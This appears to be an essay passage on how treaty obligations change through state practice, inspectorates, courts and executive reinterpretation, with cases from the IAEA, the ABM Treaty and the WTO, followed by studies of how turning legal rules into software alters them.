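Siam had said nothing. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the same Court dealt with a state that had made its disagreement plain.

The whaling convention of 1946 lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". In the 1980s its parties set commercial catch limits at zero, and Japan then used this exception to hunt whales in the Antarctic. The programme it began there in 2005 aimed to take 50 fin whales, 50 humpbacks and about 850 minke whales a year. Australia sued, arguing that this was commercial whaling presented as research, and New Zealand intervened.

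Both pointed to resolutions of the International Whaling Commission, where the parties to the convention meet. Some urged governments to kill whales for research only when other methods could not answer an important question. If the resolutions recorded the parties' agreed reading of the exception, Japan's programme was hard to defend, whatever its scientific value.

The judges held that the Commission's recommendations can be relevant to interpretation when the parties adopt them unanimously or by consensus. But many had passed without the support of all parties, and in particular without Japan's, so they were neither a subsequent agreement nor practice that established one. Those that had passed by consensus asked governments to consider whether non-lethal methods would work, but did not forbid killing whales whenever such methods would.

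Japan still lost, by twelve votes to four. The judges asked whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable for its stated scientific aims. They found that Japan had not justified the number of whales it planned to kill, had hardly examined whether it could use other methods, and had published little after killing about 3,600 minke whales. They also held that Japan had to give the recommendations due regard because it had a duty to cooperate with the Whaling Commission. The resolutions affected what Japan had to consider, although they could not settle what the exception meant.

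A majority of the parties could not give the exception a new meaning over Japan's objection, but the Court's sixteen judges could decide what it meant because Japan had accepted the Court's authority to do so. Without a court, Japan would have kept its own reading despite the resolutions Australia relied on, because the rule against binding a dissenter would still have applied.

### Words that grow

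A treaty's requirements sometimes change even though no party has agreed to a new reading. An 1858 treaty gave Nicaragua sovereignty over the San Juan River and gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of it "con objetos de comercio". In *Navigational Rights* (2009), Nicaragua argued that the phrase meant "with articles of trade" and that Costa Rican boats could therefore carry goods but not tourists. The International Court of Justice read it as "for the purposes of commerce". It then had to decide whether "commerce" still meant what it had meant in 1858.

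The court held that "commerce" had its modern meaning. When states use a generic term in a treaty meant to last a very long time, they must know its meaning is likely to change, and a court should presume they intended it to. Carrying tourists for money is commerce today, so Costa Rica's right of navigation covered it. The right did not extend to Costa Rican police boats, because policing is not commerce under either the old or the modern meaning.

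On this reasoning, the river rules changed in practice while the parties' original bargain stayed the same. Judge Leonid Skotnikov reached the same result for a different reason. He doubted that the parties of 1858 had meant the word's meaning to evolve, and relied instead on the fact that Costa Rica had run tourist trips on the river for at least a decade without a protest from Nicaragua. The difference matters to a state that opposes such a change, because a timely protest may prevent a change that depends on practice but not one that follows from a word the parties always meant to evolve.

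The Commission's 2018 conclusions connect the two routes by stating that practice may help to show whether the parties meant a term to evolve. Much then depends on whether a judge considers the term generic. "Commerce" is plainly generic, "watershed" is not, and "training run", in the invented AI agreement, could be argued either way.

The Court also remarked in the river case that practice can lead to a departure from the parties' original intent, through a tacit agreement between them. This is close to what the delegates deleted in 1968, and it goes further than anything the Commission was willing to say nine years after the case.

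### What lawful change through practice requires

Practice can change what a treaty requires if a party's own conduct reflects a view of what the treaty means, and the other parties all know of that conduct and accept it. A dispute over an island in the Chobe River shows how strict this test can be. An 1890 treaty between Britain and Germany put the border between what are now Botswana and Namibia in the river's main channel, but didn't settle which of two channels that was. Namibia relied on decades of farming on the island by people from its side. In *Kasikili/Sedudu Island* (1999), the International Court of Justice required proof that the farming reflected a belief by the authorities on Namibia's side about the treaty border, and that the authorities across the river had been fully aware of this and had accepted it. Namibia could prove neither, and the court ruled that the island belonged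 to Botswana.

The requirement that a state knew of something is looser when the state has received the relevant document. Nobody proved that any Siamese minister had noticed in 1908 that the line ran north of the temple. The judges treated Siam as knowing what a careful official would have seen, and they took into account the expertise of the officers who had received copies. A government that accepts another state's technical work without checking it therefore risks being bound by its errors, and the same risk would arise if the work were software. The risk should be smaller where the work hides the choice that matters, because an official can see on a map that a temple is on the wrong side of the border, but only an expert could work out the border from a table of survey readings.

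Every party has to accept the reading, which is easier to establish between two states than among dozens. A single open objection, such as Japan's, prevents an agreed reading, though the other parties' practice may still carry some weight under Article 32. Silence can count as acceptance only if the situation called for a reaction and the state was able to give one. Koo's account of Siam under French pressure is an argument about whether Siam was able to react, and the majority never properly answered it.

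It is unsettled whether practice that meets all these conditions can take a treaty beyond any reasonable reading of its words. The Commission's text suggests that it normally cannot. In Preah Vihear, however, the International Court of Justice upheld a boundary line wherever it departed from the watershed, and treated this as interpretation. The safest course for a state that disagrees with a practice is to say so in writing, even while following it. The Court pointed out that Thailand could have used the French map in 1947 without giving up its claim by telling France that it did not accept the map as correct.

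## What have inspectorates, tribunals and governments done by reinterpreting treaties?

Two governments that inspect each other soon learn how the other side interprets their treaty. When an international organisation carries out the inspections, its staff need their own interpretation, which they apply to every state they visit.

Arms control agreements commonly rely either on the parties to inspect each other or on an institution to inspect them. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden keeps a database of arms control agreements made between 1959 and 2015. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) used it to classify 99 mechanisms for checking compliance. In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other under 95% of the 61 mechanisms. In agreements among more states, they did so under 53% of the 38 mechanisms, while a body created by the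 treaty did the inspecting under 26% and an existing outside body under 21%. Institutions ran only about a fifth of all the mechanisms, but they were responsible for nine of the 13 challenge verifications, which deal with suspected violations.

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) attributes the split to the number of parties. Two states can organise mutual inspection, but dozens would struggle to, and governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. The figures count mechanisms rather than visits, so an inspection right that no state has ever used counts as much as a busy inspectorate's routine inspections. Thirteen challenge mechanisms are also too few to support much of a conclusion.

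States that inspect each other usually keep control of how their treaties are interpreted. Under the START treaties, which cut American and Russian nuclear arsenals, a joint commission could settle an interpretation only if both sides agreed (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had more freedom to interpret rules itself.

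### Iraq's undeclared programme

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert uranium or plutonium from civil uses to weapons. States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 without nuclear weapons promised never to make them and to accept the Agency's inspections. Each signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the Agency, based on a template that member states negotiated in 1970 and 1971. Under this agreement, the government declares its nuclear material and inspectors check the declaration.

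Paragraph 2 of the template gives the Agency the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards apply to "all source or special fissionable material" in the state's peaceful activities. An inspector could read this as a duty to check that the state's declaration is correct, or also that it is complete, which involves looking for material the government has left out.

For about twenty years, inspectors concentrated on what states had declared. In 1991, it emerged that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while under inspection. According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, inspectors had repeatedly missed undeclared sites because they focused on declared ones.

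The Agency's Board of Governors, which now has 35 member states, endorsed the wider reading in a series of decisions. Rockwood (2014), who worked in the Agency's legal office from 1985 to 2013, describes each one in *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. In September 1991 the Board asked the director general to verify the correctness and completeness of South Africa's inventory. In February 1992 its chairman read out a summary in which the Board reaffirmed the Agency's right to ensure that all material in peaceful use was under safeguards. A year later, after inspectors found an anomaly in North Korea's first declaration, the Board called access to further sites there "essential and urgent". In March 1995 it declared that safeguards under all comprehensive agreements should cover completeness.

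The Agency thought this reading gave it only some of the powers it wanted. Its permanent staff, the secretariat, divided their plans for finding hidden activities into measures they thought existing agreements already allowed and measures they thought might need new legal authority. IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) lists environmental sampling and satellite imagery in the first group. The second group went into the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997 and which each state is free to accept or refuse. A state that accepts must tell inspectors about its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to nuclear waste, and open every building on a nuclear site at short notice. It must also report nuclear research that uses no nuclear material.

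The Agency therefore relied on interpretation for the first group of measures and asked for consent to the second. Critics still dispute whether the first group also needed consent.

### Was completeness always in the text?

Rockwood relies on the word "all". She adds that the drafters of 1970–71 rejected a proposal to confine inspection to material the state had reported. On her account, inspectors had kept to declared material in practice, but the law had never required them to.

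The law professor Dan Joyner calls this revisionist in Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014). He points out that paragraph 2 applies safeguards "in accordance with the terms of this Agreement", and that the other terms set out procedures for checking declarations. The exception is the special inspection, which the Agency can request if it finds the state's information inadequate. If the Agency could already search for undeclared material wherever it liked, he argues, a state would reduce the Agency's powers by accepting the Additional Protocol, which limits where and how inspectors may go. He also quotes Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the Agency, who wrote that for decades it was expected only to verify what states had declared.

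Rockwood answers that the original agreement gives the Agency the right to verify completeness, while the protocol gives it better tools for doing so. This is a fair answer, because special inspections were so hard to invoke that the Agency had almost never used them. The provision for special inspections also counts against Joyner's view, since it would have little point if the agreement did not cover undeclared material.

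Joyner is more convincing about what people believed before 1991. Rockwood herself says the narrow reading was the conventional belief of the time, though she calls it "ill-founded". If states and officials held that belief, the first twenty years of inspections reflected their view of the law and not just habit, and that kind of practice can count in interpreting a treaty.

He also argues that the Board could not settle the matter, because each safeguards agreement is a separate treaty between the Agency and one state. The Board can speak for the Agency, but a decision by 35 governments cannot by itself show that a particular state, such as Iran, accepted the wider reading. That depends on what the state said and did afterwards.

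On balance, the wider reading is reasonable and the text allowed it from the start, but adopting it in 1991 still changed what the Agency demanded. States that had signed in the 1970s expecting an audit of their accounts now faced an inspectorate that could ask what those accounts left out. The practical change was smaller for states that refused the protocol. The Agency still concludes only that their declared material remains in peaceful use, because it lacks the means to give credible assurance that nothing is hidden.

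### The state-level concept

The next change was harder to see. Criteria from the late 1980s had set how often and how thoroughly inspectors checked each type of facility, largely regardless of country. Under what the secretariat came to call the "state-level concept", its staff plan inspections for the state as a whole. They start by identifying every technically plausible way that state could obtain material for a bomb. A state with only one reactor, for example, might divert used fuel and extract the plutonium at a hidden plant. Inspectors would then look for signs of such a plant, perhaps by taking environmental samples at research institutes.

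The staff also consider six "state-specific factors", including the state's nuclear capabilities and how well it cooperates. This can lead to fewer inspections. In Rockwood's example, inspectors could visit a power reactor once a year instead of four times if the Agency was satisfied that the state had no hidden plant for processing the fuel.

The IAEA secretariat introduced the term "state-level concept" in its safeguards report for 2004. By 2013 it had tailored safeguards plans to 53 states and intended to do the same for the rest. The approach had gone by several names, and according to the Carnegie Endowment (2014), some governments could not tell whether "information-driven safeguards", "integrated safeguards" and the "state-level concept" were the same thing.

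Russia attacked the concept at a Board meeting in June 2012, which astonished others in the room. Russia wanted the concept submitted to the Board for approval. *Russia's Safeguards Problem* (Hibbs 2012) reported that the secretariat claimed sole authority over how to implement safeguards. The secretariat relied partly on a 2002 decision in which the Board had "taken note" of an earlier version. Rockwood explains that taking note of a document acknowledges it without approving or disapproving it, so the secretariat was treating a neutral acknowledgement as permission.

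Two years later, Russia's ambassador, Berdennikov (2014), set out the full case in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*. He accepted that safeguards must change with the world, but objected that the secretariat would now decide how often and how intensively to inspect each state, based partly on its own opinion of the state's cooperation. It could also use information from other governments, organisations and private individuals, and member states would have to trust its choice of sources. He said interested parties might make false allegations to put pressure on a state, and intelligence services might use the Agency to check their own information. He wanted the secretariat to disclose where such information came from and defend it in open debate.

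The secretariat replied with an 11-page report in 2013 and one of more than 60 pages in 2014. In the second, the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the director general promised that the concept would create no new rights or obligations, "nor any modification in the interpretation" of existing ones. His legal argument was that when the Board approves a safeguards agreement, it authorises the director general to implement it. He again asked the Board only to take note of the report.

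In September 2014 Russia tried to get the General Conference, where all member states sit, to adopt several of these promises as its own. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Fourth Meeting* (2015), Sweden thought the new paragraphs would polarise the discussion, and the United States complained that they went well beyond what the secretariat had promised. When Russia's delegate welcomed the absence of objections to his principles, Finland's delegate replied that her failure to comment so far did not mean she agreed.

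The conference settled on a resolution by consensus. Berdennikov thought its most useful paragraph was the one requiring the state's agreement on practical arrangements for new measures in the field. He said states had until then feared that "consultation" would mean a briefing on what the inspectors had already decided.

Many diplomats doubted that Russia's objections were really about safeguards. Most of the people Hibbs asked attributed them to Russia's wider quarrels with the United States, and Rockwood notes that Russia, as a nuclear-armed state, has no comprehensive safeguards agreement. But a bad motive would not make the objections wrong, and Argentina, Brazil and Egypt also asked for firmer assurances in 2014.

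The director general's promise is true of the agreement's text and of states' duties under it, but less convincing as a claim that nothing about interpretation had changed. Before deciding how often to inspect, somebody has to decide what counts as a nuclear-related capability or as poor cooperation, and those decisions affect what the agreement means for a particular state. The secretariat writes each state's plan in an internal document. It consults the state, particularly about measures that inspectors will carry out on its territory, but it need not show the state the analysis behind them.

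The dispute continues. At the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov* called the tailored plans "merely an experiment" until the Board receives a full report and decides. In September, according to RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026), the General Conference did not adopt any of its five traditional resolutions, including the one on safeguards. Russia's mission in Vienna, which announced the failure, did not blame the state-level concept for it.

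### An announcement on television

The Reagan administration changed its reading of a treaty much more abruptly. On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, the President's national security adviser, told a television interviewer that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States to develop and test space weapons that used new technology. The government had held the opposite view since signing the treaty with the Soviet Union in 1972.

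The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences against long-range nuclear missiles because each side feared that an opponent with a good defence might be tempted to strike first. In Article V, the parties agreed not to develop, test or deploy anti-missile systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, announced in 1983, was a research programme for such a defence, and some of its designs used lasers in orbit.

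The new reading depended on what counted as an anti-missile system. Article II defined one as a system to counter strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that this covered only the kinds of equipment that existed in 1972. Systems based on "other physical principles", such as lasers, came under a separate agreed statement attached to the treaty. That statement required the parties to discuss limits on such systems if anyone created them, and restricted deployment without mentioning development or testing. Sofaer thought the statement would have been unnecessary if the treaty itself already covered future technology.

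On the traditional reading, "currently" showed that the list described the equipment of the day, so Article V banned testing lasers in space. The agreed statement still had a purpose on this reading, because it covered new technology at fixed sites on land, where the parties could develop and test it but not deploy it without further agreement.

Sofaer's reading gives the agreed statement more effect, but it makes the word "currently" nearly redundant. It also makes Article V an odd bargain, since the two governments would have banned tests of the space weapons they knew how to build but allowed tests of any they might invent later.

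Most of the surviving American negotiators rejected the broad reading. Gerard Smith, who had led the delegation, and John Rhinelander, its legal adviser, insisted that the treaty banned developing or testing any space-based system. Paul Nitze, another negotiator who was by then advising the administration, sided with Sofaer. The Soviet government publicly rejected the broad reading within weeks. Eight days after McFarlane's interview, Secretary of State George Shultz announced a compromise under which the administration considered the broad reading "fully justified" but would keep its programme within the narrow one.

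The Senate also objected. Under the American constitution, the President can ratify a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, and officials had explained this treaty to senators before they voted in 1972. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, studied the records and presented his conclusions in three speeches in March 1987. He found that the officials had described a ban that covered space-based lasers, and that neither the negotiating record nor the two governments' later conduct supported Sofaer's interpretation.

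The administration's best reply was about reciprocity. If Soviet negotiators had never accepted a ban on testing new technology, what American officials told American senators could not bind Moscow, and the United States would be keeping a promise its rival had not made. The logic is sound, but it depends on Soviet negotiators having refused the ban, and Nunn concluded from the record that they had accepted it.

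Congress first limited spending in late 1987 to tests that fitted the traditional reading. The Senate could then set a more general rule, because Reagan needed its consent to a new treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles. In May 1988 the senators consented by 93 votes to 5, on the condition that the United States would interpret the treaty according to the understanding that they and the President shared at the time. They based that understanding on the text, the terms of their consent and officials' authoritative explanations. No President could adopt a different reading without a new statute or the Senate's consent to a further treaty or protocol. Reagan objected that the condition could not alter his constitutional powers, but the Senate has since affirmed that the condition's principles apply to all treaties.

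The condition is a domestic rule, so a foreign government need not accept the senators' understanding as the meaning of the treaty. But it stops a President from presenting one reading to win their votes and another afterwards. The Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional reading of the 1972 treaty in 1993. George W. Bush, who wanted defences that the treaty prohibited, gave six months' notice and withdrew in 2002. The treaty allowed withdrawal, so he did not need to argue about the meaning of "currently".

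### The arithmetic of zeroing

In the World Trade Organization (WTO), judges produced the new readings, and a government objected. A company "dumps" a product if it sells it abroad for less than at home. If the imports harm producers in the importing country, WTO rules let that country add a duty to cancel the price difference, called the dumping margin.

Suppose a manufacturer sells two models of washing machine for $500 each at home. It exports one of the first model at $450 and one of the second at $550. The first export is $50 below the home price and the second is $50 above it, so the differences cancel out and the dumping margin is zero. But American officials counted the second difference as zero instead of minus $50. That left $50 of dumping on exports worth $1,000, a margin of 5%. This method, called zeroing, can raise a duty or create one where the full average would give none.

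The Anti-Dumping Agreement of 1994 did not mention zeroing. It told investigators using the usual method of comparing averages to use the prices of "all comparable export transactions". The WTO's Appellate Body, a standing panel of seven that heard appeals on legal questions, ruled in 2001 that the European Union could not zero when it calculated duties on Indian bed linen. It reasoned that an investigator who sets some results to zero has not fully taken account of all the transactions. In later cases it extended the ban to other methods and to the periodic reviews in which American officials recalculate duties. The text gave less support for these rulings, and the Appellate Body relied mainly on the idea that a dumping margin applies to a product as a whole, not to individual sales.

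American negotiators thought they had protected themselves against this. Under Article 17.6(ii) of the same agreement, a panel must apply the customary rules of treaty interpretation, but if a provision "admits of more than one permissible interpretation", the panel must accept an investigator's measure that rests on any of them. The clause resembles the second step of Chevron. The Appellate Body never used the clause to uphold zeroing. In 2009 it reasoned that the rules of interpretation are meant to narrow the range of meanings and could not make two contradictory readings both permissible.

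This left the clause with very little effect. Several first-instance panels had found that the agreement allowed zeroing in periodic reviews, which is decent evidence that the reading was at least permissible. The Appellate Body reversed them. In 2008 it added that panels should follow its earlier reasoning unless they had "cogent reasons" not to, although the WTO agreements contain no formal rule of precedent.

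The American government mostly complied. It stopped zeroing in ordinary investigations in 2007 and in reviews in 2012, but kept it for certain cases of targeted dumping. The Appellate Body ruled against that practice too in 2016. By then, American officials had come to see a pattern in the rulings. The WTO's dispute rules say that judges "cannot add to or diminish the rights and obligations" that members have agreed, and the United States accused the Appellate Body of breaking this rule. In a February 2020 report, the US Trade Representative made this charge along with others, such as missing the 90-day limit for deciding appeals and giving opinions on questions that didn't need to be answered.

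WTO members fill Appellate Body seats by consensus, so any one of them can prevent an appointment. The United States blocked the reappointment of a South Korean member in 2016 and from 2017 blocked every appointment. An appeal needs three members, and on 11 December 2019 only one was left, so the Appellate Body could hear no new cases.

### The case for the Appellate Body

Its defenders, who include the European Union, Canada and many developing countries, start with the text, which strongly says "all" transactions. A method that ignores the size of every expensive sale fits that wording badly. The judges also had to fill a gap the negotiators had left, and whatever they decided, one side would have said it had never agreed to that. The United States had won most of the disputes it brought, so it is hard to believe that the judges were biased against it.

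The defenders also point out that WTO members can lawfully overrule the judges, either by adopting a binding interpretation by a three-quarters vote or by amending the agreement. The United States asked for permission to zero in the Doha trade negotiations and did not get it. Other governments concluded that it was vetoing judges to get what it could not persuade members to grant. American officials concluded that an appeals court could create an obligation by ruling and then leave the losing state to find a majority to remove it.

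The first ruling on zeroing is easy to defend, but the later ones are much less so. The Appellate Body might have kept its authority without giving up much if it had accepted zeroing in periodic reviews, and the deference clause gave it a respectable reason to do so. But the American charge of overreach does not explain why every vacancy had to stay empty. In 2019 the New Zealand ambassador David Walker drafted a decision that restated the limits on the judges' powers and answered most of the complaints, and the United States rejected that too.

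The last judge on the WTO's Appellate Body left in November 2020. By 2025 a group of 130 WTO members had proposed more than eighty times to fill the seats, and the United States had refused each time. Panels still hear disputes, but a losing government can keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing it to the empty body. The United States did this in 2023 after losing cases about its tariffs on steel and aluminium.

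Since 2020 the European Union, China, Brazil and others, but not the United States, have used an interim arrangement that sends their appeals to arbitrators. In the first ruling under it, in a 2022 dispute over Colombian duties on frozen fries, the arbitrators gave the deference clause more weight than the Appellate Body had. They accepted that an investigator's reading can be permissible even if they would have chosen another.

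### Notice, challenge and result

| Reading | How others learned of it | Who could contest it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards cover undeclared material (1991–95) | Board decisions | Member states, and any state that refused access | It became Agency policy, with new powers left to a voluntary protocol |
| State-level concept (from 2004) | Secretariat reports, under changing names | The Board and General Conference, though each state's plan is internal | Written assurances and more consultation, without Russia's acceptance |
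| Missile defence (1985) | A television interview, then official statements | The Soviet Union, the negotiators and Congress | The government never tested under it and dropped it in 1993 |
| Zeroing (from 2001) | Published rulings with reasons | Governments in later cases, or three-quarters of members by vote | The United States largely complied, then stopped the appeals |

Announcing a reinterpretation publicly did little to make it acceptable. The Reagan administration's reinterpretation was the most conspicuous of the four and the least successful, because its opponents knew at once what to object to and Congress could refuse to pay for the tests. The Appellate Body also explained its rulings publicly and at length, but the United States had no realistic way to reverse them, so it attacked the institution. Hoadly thought that lawmakers keep their power if they can see what interpreters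 do and can step in. WTO members could see what the Appellate Body did, but they could not step in because a three-quarters vote was too hard to assemble.

The same IAEA inspectorate was behind both changes, but they were made differently. In the 1990s the Board endorsed the principle in a series of decisions, and the secretariat asked for a new agreement when it wanted powers it doubted it had. For the state-level concept, the secretariat asked governments to take note of a method and kept the plans for individual states in internal files. Governments that disliked the first change could quote the decision they opposed. Under the state-level concept, a government that suspects unfair treatment can see more inspectors arriving but may be unable to tell whether they have reinterpreted its obligations or merely found a reason to check them.

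## What happens to a rule when people turn it into software?

A government that dislikes the IAEA's plan for inspecting it can question the officials who wrote the plan, and those officials know they made judgements. A programmer who turns a rule into software may choose one reading of it without noticing that others were possible. Researchers have studied this by giving several programmers the same rule and comparing the software they write.

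### None to 500 tickets for one drive

A speed limit seems about as easy to automate as a law can be, because it contains a number and a driver who exceeds it breaks the law whether or not they meant to. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested this. They recorded the speed of a Toyota Prius on an hour-long commute, then gave the readings and the speed limits along the route to 52 computer science students at West Point, the American military academy. Each student had two weeks to write a program that would detect violations and issue mock tickets.

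The number of tickets for this one drive ranged from none at all to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*. The strictest approach could produce more than 500 tickets in an hour, on a route that never had more than two police cars and often had none.

The programmers had to decide how to count offences. A car that stays above the limit for several minutes produces many readings, which could be one offence or many. If the driver briefly drops below the limit and then exceeds it again, that may be a second offence. An inspector deciding whether several stages of training are one "training run" would face much the same problem.

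They also had to decide how much speeding to tolerate. A police officer who ignores a driver doing 62 in a 55 mph zone is declining to enforce the limit, not interpreting it differently, and can still stop the next driver. In Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), Hartzog pointed out that people can use this discretion after the event, whereas the designers of an automated system must predict the circumstances. If a programmer sets a tolerance of 7 mph, 62 becomes the limit in practice for everybody.

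The researchers asked some students to write programs that enforced the letter of the law and others to write programs that enforced its intent. A third group worked from a written specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked. The "letter" programs in particular issued far more tickets than a police officer would. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reported that the researchers attributed the differences between programs to the programmers' assumptions, such as whether to punish every violation or tolerate minor ones. Because the groups had different instructions, the full range of results exaggerates how much programmers would differ if given the same ones. Programs written from the specification still differed, but by less.

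The researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All but one said no, and the other said yes, provided she could add a secret exemption for herself.

### Three kinds of debt

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) chose a rule with a settled part and a vague part. An American bankruptcy court can cancel many of a person's debts, but section 523(a) of the Bankruptcy Code lists some that survive. Their extract covers debts from fraud and similar wrongdoing, domestic support such as child maintenance, and student funding that the debtor must repay. A court may cancel the student debt if repaying it would impose an "undue hardship" on the debtor and the debtor's dependents.

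Courts agree that they must consider each debt separately. A person who owes both child support and a student loan has to pay the child support but can still ask the court to cancel the loan.

Fifteen teams each built a web tool to ask debtors about their circumstances and predict whether the section applied. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The researchers then tested the tools on imaginary debtors with different combinations of debts. Only two tools gave correct and complete advice on all three kinds, one from each type of team.

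Several teams of computer scientists concluded that fraudsters could escape their debts in bankruptcy by taking out a student loan. One participant said this "doesn't seem right" but thought it was what the text meant, and these teams built the loophole into their tools. Other teams thought that anyone who had ever paid child support was barred from bankruptcy. Their tools did not collect information about these users' other debts, so a parent with a student loan would not learn from the tool that a court might cancel it.

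The law students generally explained the section correctly, but their teams made mistakes in passing the explanation to the programmer. Spoken instructions caused confusion, so most of these teams wrote an outline or drew a flowchart for the programmer to follow. Some outlines did not show where the questions should end, and others left out people with several debts. The programmers still treated the outline as authoritative. When one law student noticed that the tool jumped to the wrong question, the programmer replied that any problem must be in the outline, and the team did not change the tool. In half of the mixed teams, the law student did not help test the tool.

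These tools therefore applied a programmer's reading of a law student's reading of the statute, and usually neither partner could check every step from statute to code. But in the mixed team that succeeded, the law student read court decisions aloud, asked what each file of code did, and eventually wrote the instructions in something close to code. In the successful pair of computer scientists, the two disagreed about whether one debt affected another, and one of them looked it up.

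### How "undue hardship" became stricter

The Bankruptcy Code does not define "undue hardship", and courts use two tests. Most apply the Brunner test, which requires debtors to show that repaying the loan would rule out even a minimal standard of living, that this is likely to last for much of the repayment period, and that they have made a good-faith effort to repay. Courts in the First and Eighth Circuits instead weigh all the circumstances, a more lenient test.

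| What the team did with "undue hardship" | Computer scientists only (9 teams) | With a law student (6 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Left the user to interpret the phrase | 6 | 0 |
| Borrowed a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Ignored it and treated all student debt as permanent | 1 | 0 |
| Wrote a strict version of the courts' tests | 0 | 5 |
| Sent the user to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

The six teams that repeated the phrase left debtors, who might have no lawyer, to interpret it. Three of these teams had found the Brunner test online but did not include it.

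The law students saw that the phrase was ambiguous, and most of them made it harsher. Three of the five strict teams used only the Brunner test. That is defensible in most of the country, where judges must apply it, but wrong in the First and Eighth Circuits. Changes in wording mattered more. Many of the law students replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people with incomes above it. One tool asked users whether they would be unable to afford "food, water, or minimal basic necessities". Judges have been more lenient, letting debtors keep small comforts such as a television or a pet.

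The law students chose the strict versions of the bankruptcy rule mainly because they believed that software needs sharp categories, and the strict versions were sharper. But the technology did not require the harsher choice, since a programmer could as easily have set the threshold at twice the poverty line. Escher and colleagues leave open whether people who encode vague rules generally make them stricter.

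The participants did not notice their mistakes. Sixteen of the 19 computer scientists and four of the six law students were willing to put their tool on a legal advice website. Fifteen of the computer scientists would also have let court clerks use it to decide cases, but none of the law students would.

The study cannot show how often professional software gets the law wrong. Its 25 participants were mostly students at one American university, the average session lasted about three hours, and they did not have to follow professional testing standards. The researchers compare these conditions to those at small non-profits and weekend programming events, and warn against applying the results to companies that have refined their products for years. One success among six teams and one among nine are also too few to show whether adding a lawyer helps. The study's strength is its record of how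 each error arose, which the researchers pieced together from conversations, saved versions of the code, and more than 100 hours of screen recordings.

### When lawyers write the code

One way to avoid a faulty hand-over is to have legally trained people do the coding. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which three legally trained research assistants encoded a 2019 Australian statute on the design and sale of financial products. The statute requires companies to state which customers a product is meant for, and it mixes precise rules with clauses that call for judgement. The financial industry wanted code it could use, but the statute proved hard to encode.

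The team repeatedly found "interpretive ambiguities", points where a plain reading of a clause gave no definite result and the coder had to look beyond it. Earlier projects had mostly given such points little attention. Researchers who encoded the British Nationality Act in 1986 reported "little difficulty" in resolving them. A year later, a group encoding British welfare law accepted that other readings were possible but did not consider accuracy critical to its experiment.

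Burdon and colleagues wanted coders to recognise which approach they were using, so they adapted three "mindsets" from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword. A coder with a technocratic mindset looks for a technological way to achieve a rule's purpose. A coherentist coder tries to keep the law consistent and stable, while a regulatory-instrumental coder asks which reading best serves the policy. In the sea bass example, a technocratic coder might measure to whichever point on the tail a camera can detect most reliably. A coherentist would check how other fisheries laws measure length, and a regulatory-instrumental coder would ask which measurement protects more young fish. Naming the approach lets critics challenge it, although it does not show which answer is right.

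The team also encoded the regulator's guide to the statute, which explains how the regulator reads the law. A coder who uses the guide to fill a gap in the statute is deferring to the regulator, much as American courts did under Chevron, except that no judge has asked whether the reading is reasonable. Unless the coder keeps the two sources separate, a bank that runs the code may not know which of its duties came from Parliament and which from the regulator.

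Legal training does not make coders agree either. Burdon and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which legally trained coders encoded the same copyright legislation in significantly different ways, even while working together. They also cite an older analysis that found 48 possible readings, some stronger than others, of a two-sentence provision. That count covers only differences in syntax, meaning the ways the provision's parts could fit together, and leaves out disagreements over vague words.

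### Citron's charge against the programmers

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron argued that programmers make policy without the procedures that policymaking requires. An American agency ordinarily makes binding rules through notice and comment. When it decides one person's case, it must usually give that person notice and a chance to respond. Citron argued that automated systems make rules and decide cases at the same time, without the safeguards of either process. If a programmer alters a rule while translating it into code, the altered rule applies to everyone whose case the system handles. The programmer has no delegated authority to make that rule, and the public, elected officials and courts cannot review it.

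Her main evidence was the Colorado Benefits Management System, which decided who could receive food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. Others wrongly denied Medicaid to pregnant women and cut off food stamps to people with past drug problems. Some gave benefits to people who did not qualify, such as college students who received food stamps without working the 20 hours a week that federal law required.

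The system produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. The Denver Post reported the problem with cancer patients in May 2005, but the state did not correct that rule until March 2007. In the meantime, caseworkers entered fictitious data to work around the errors.

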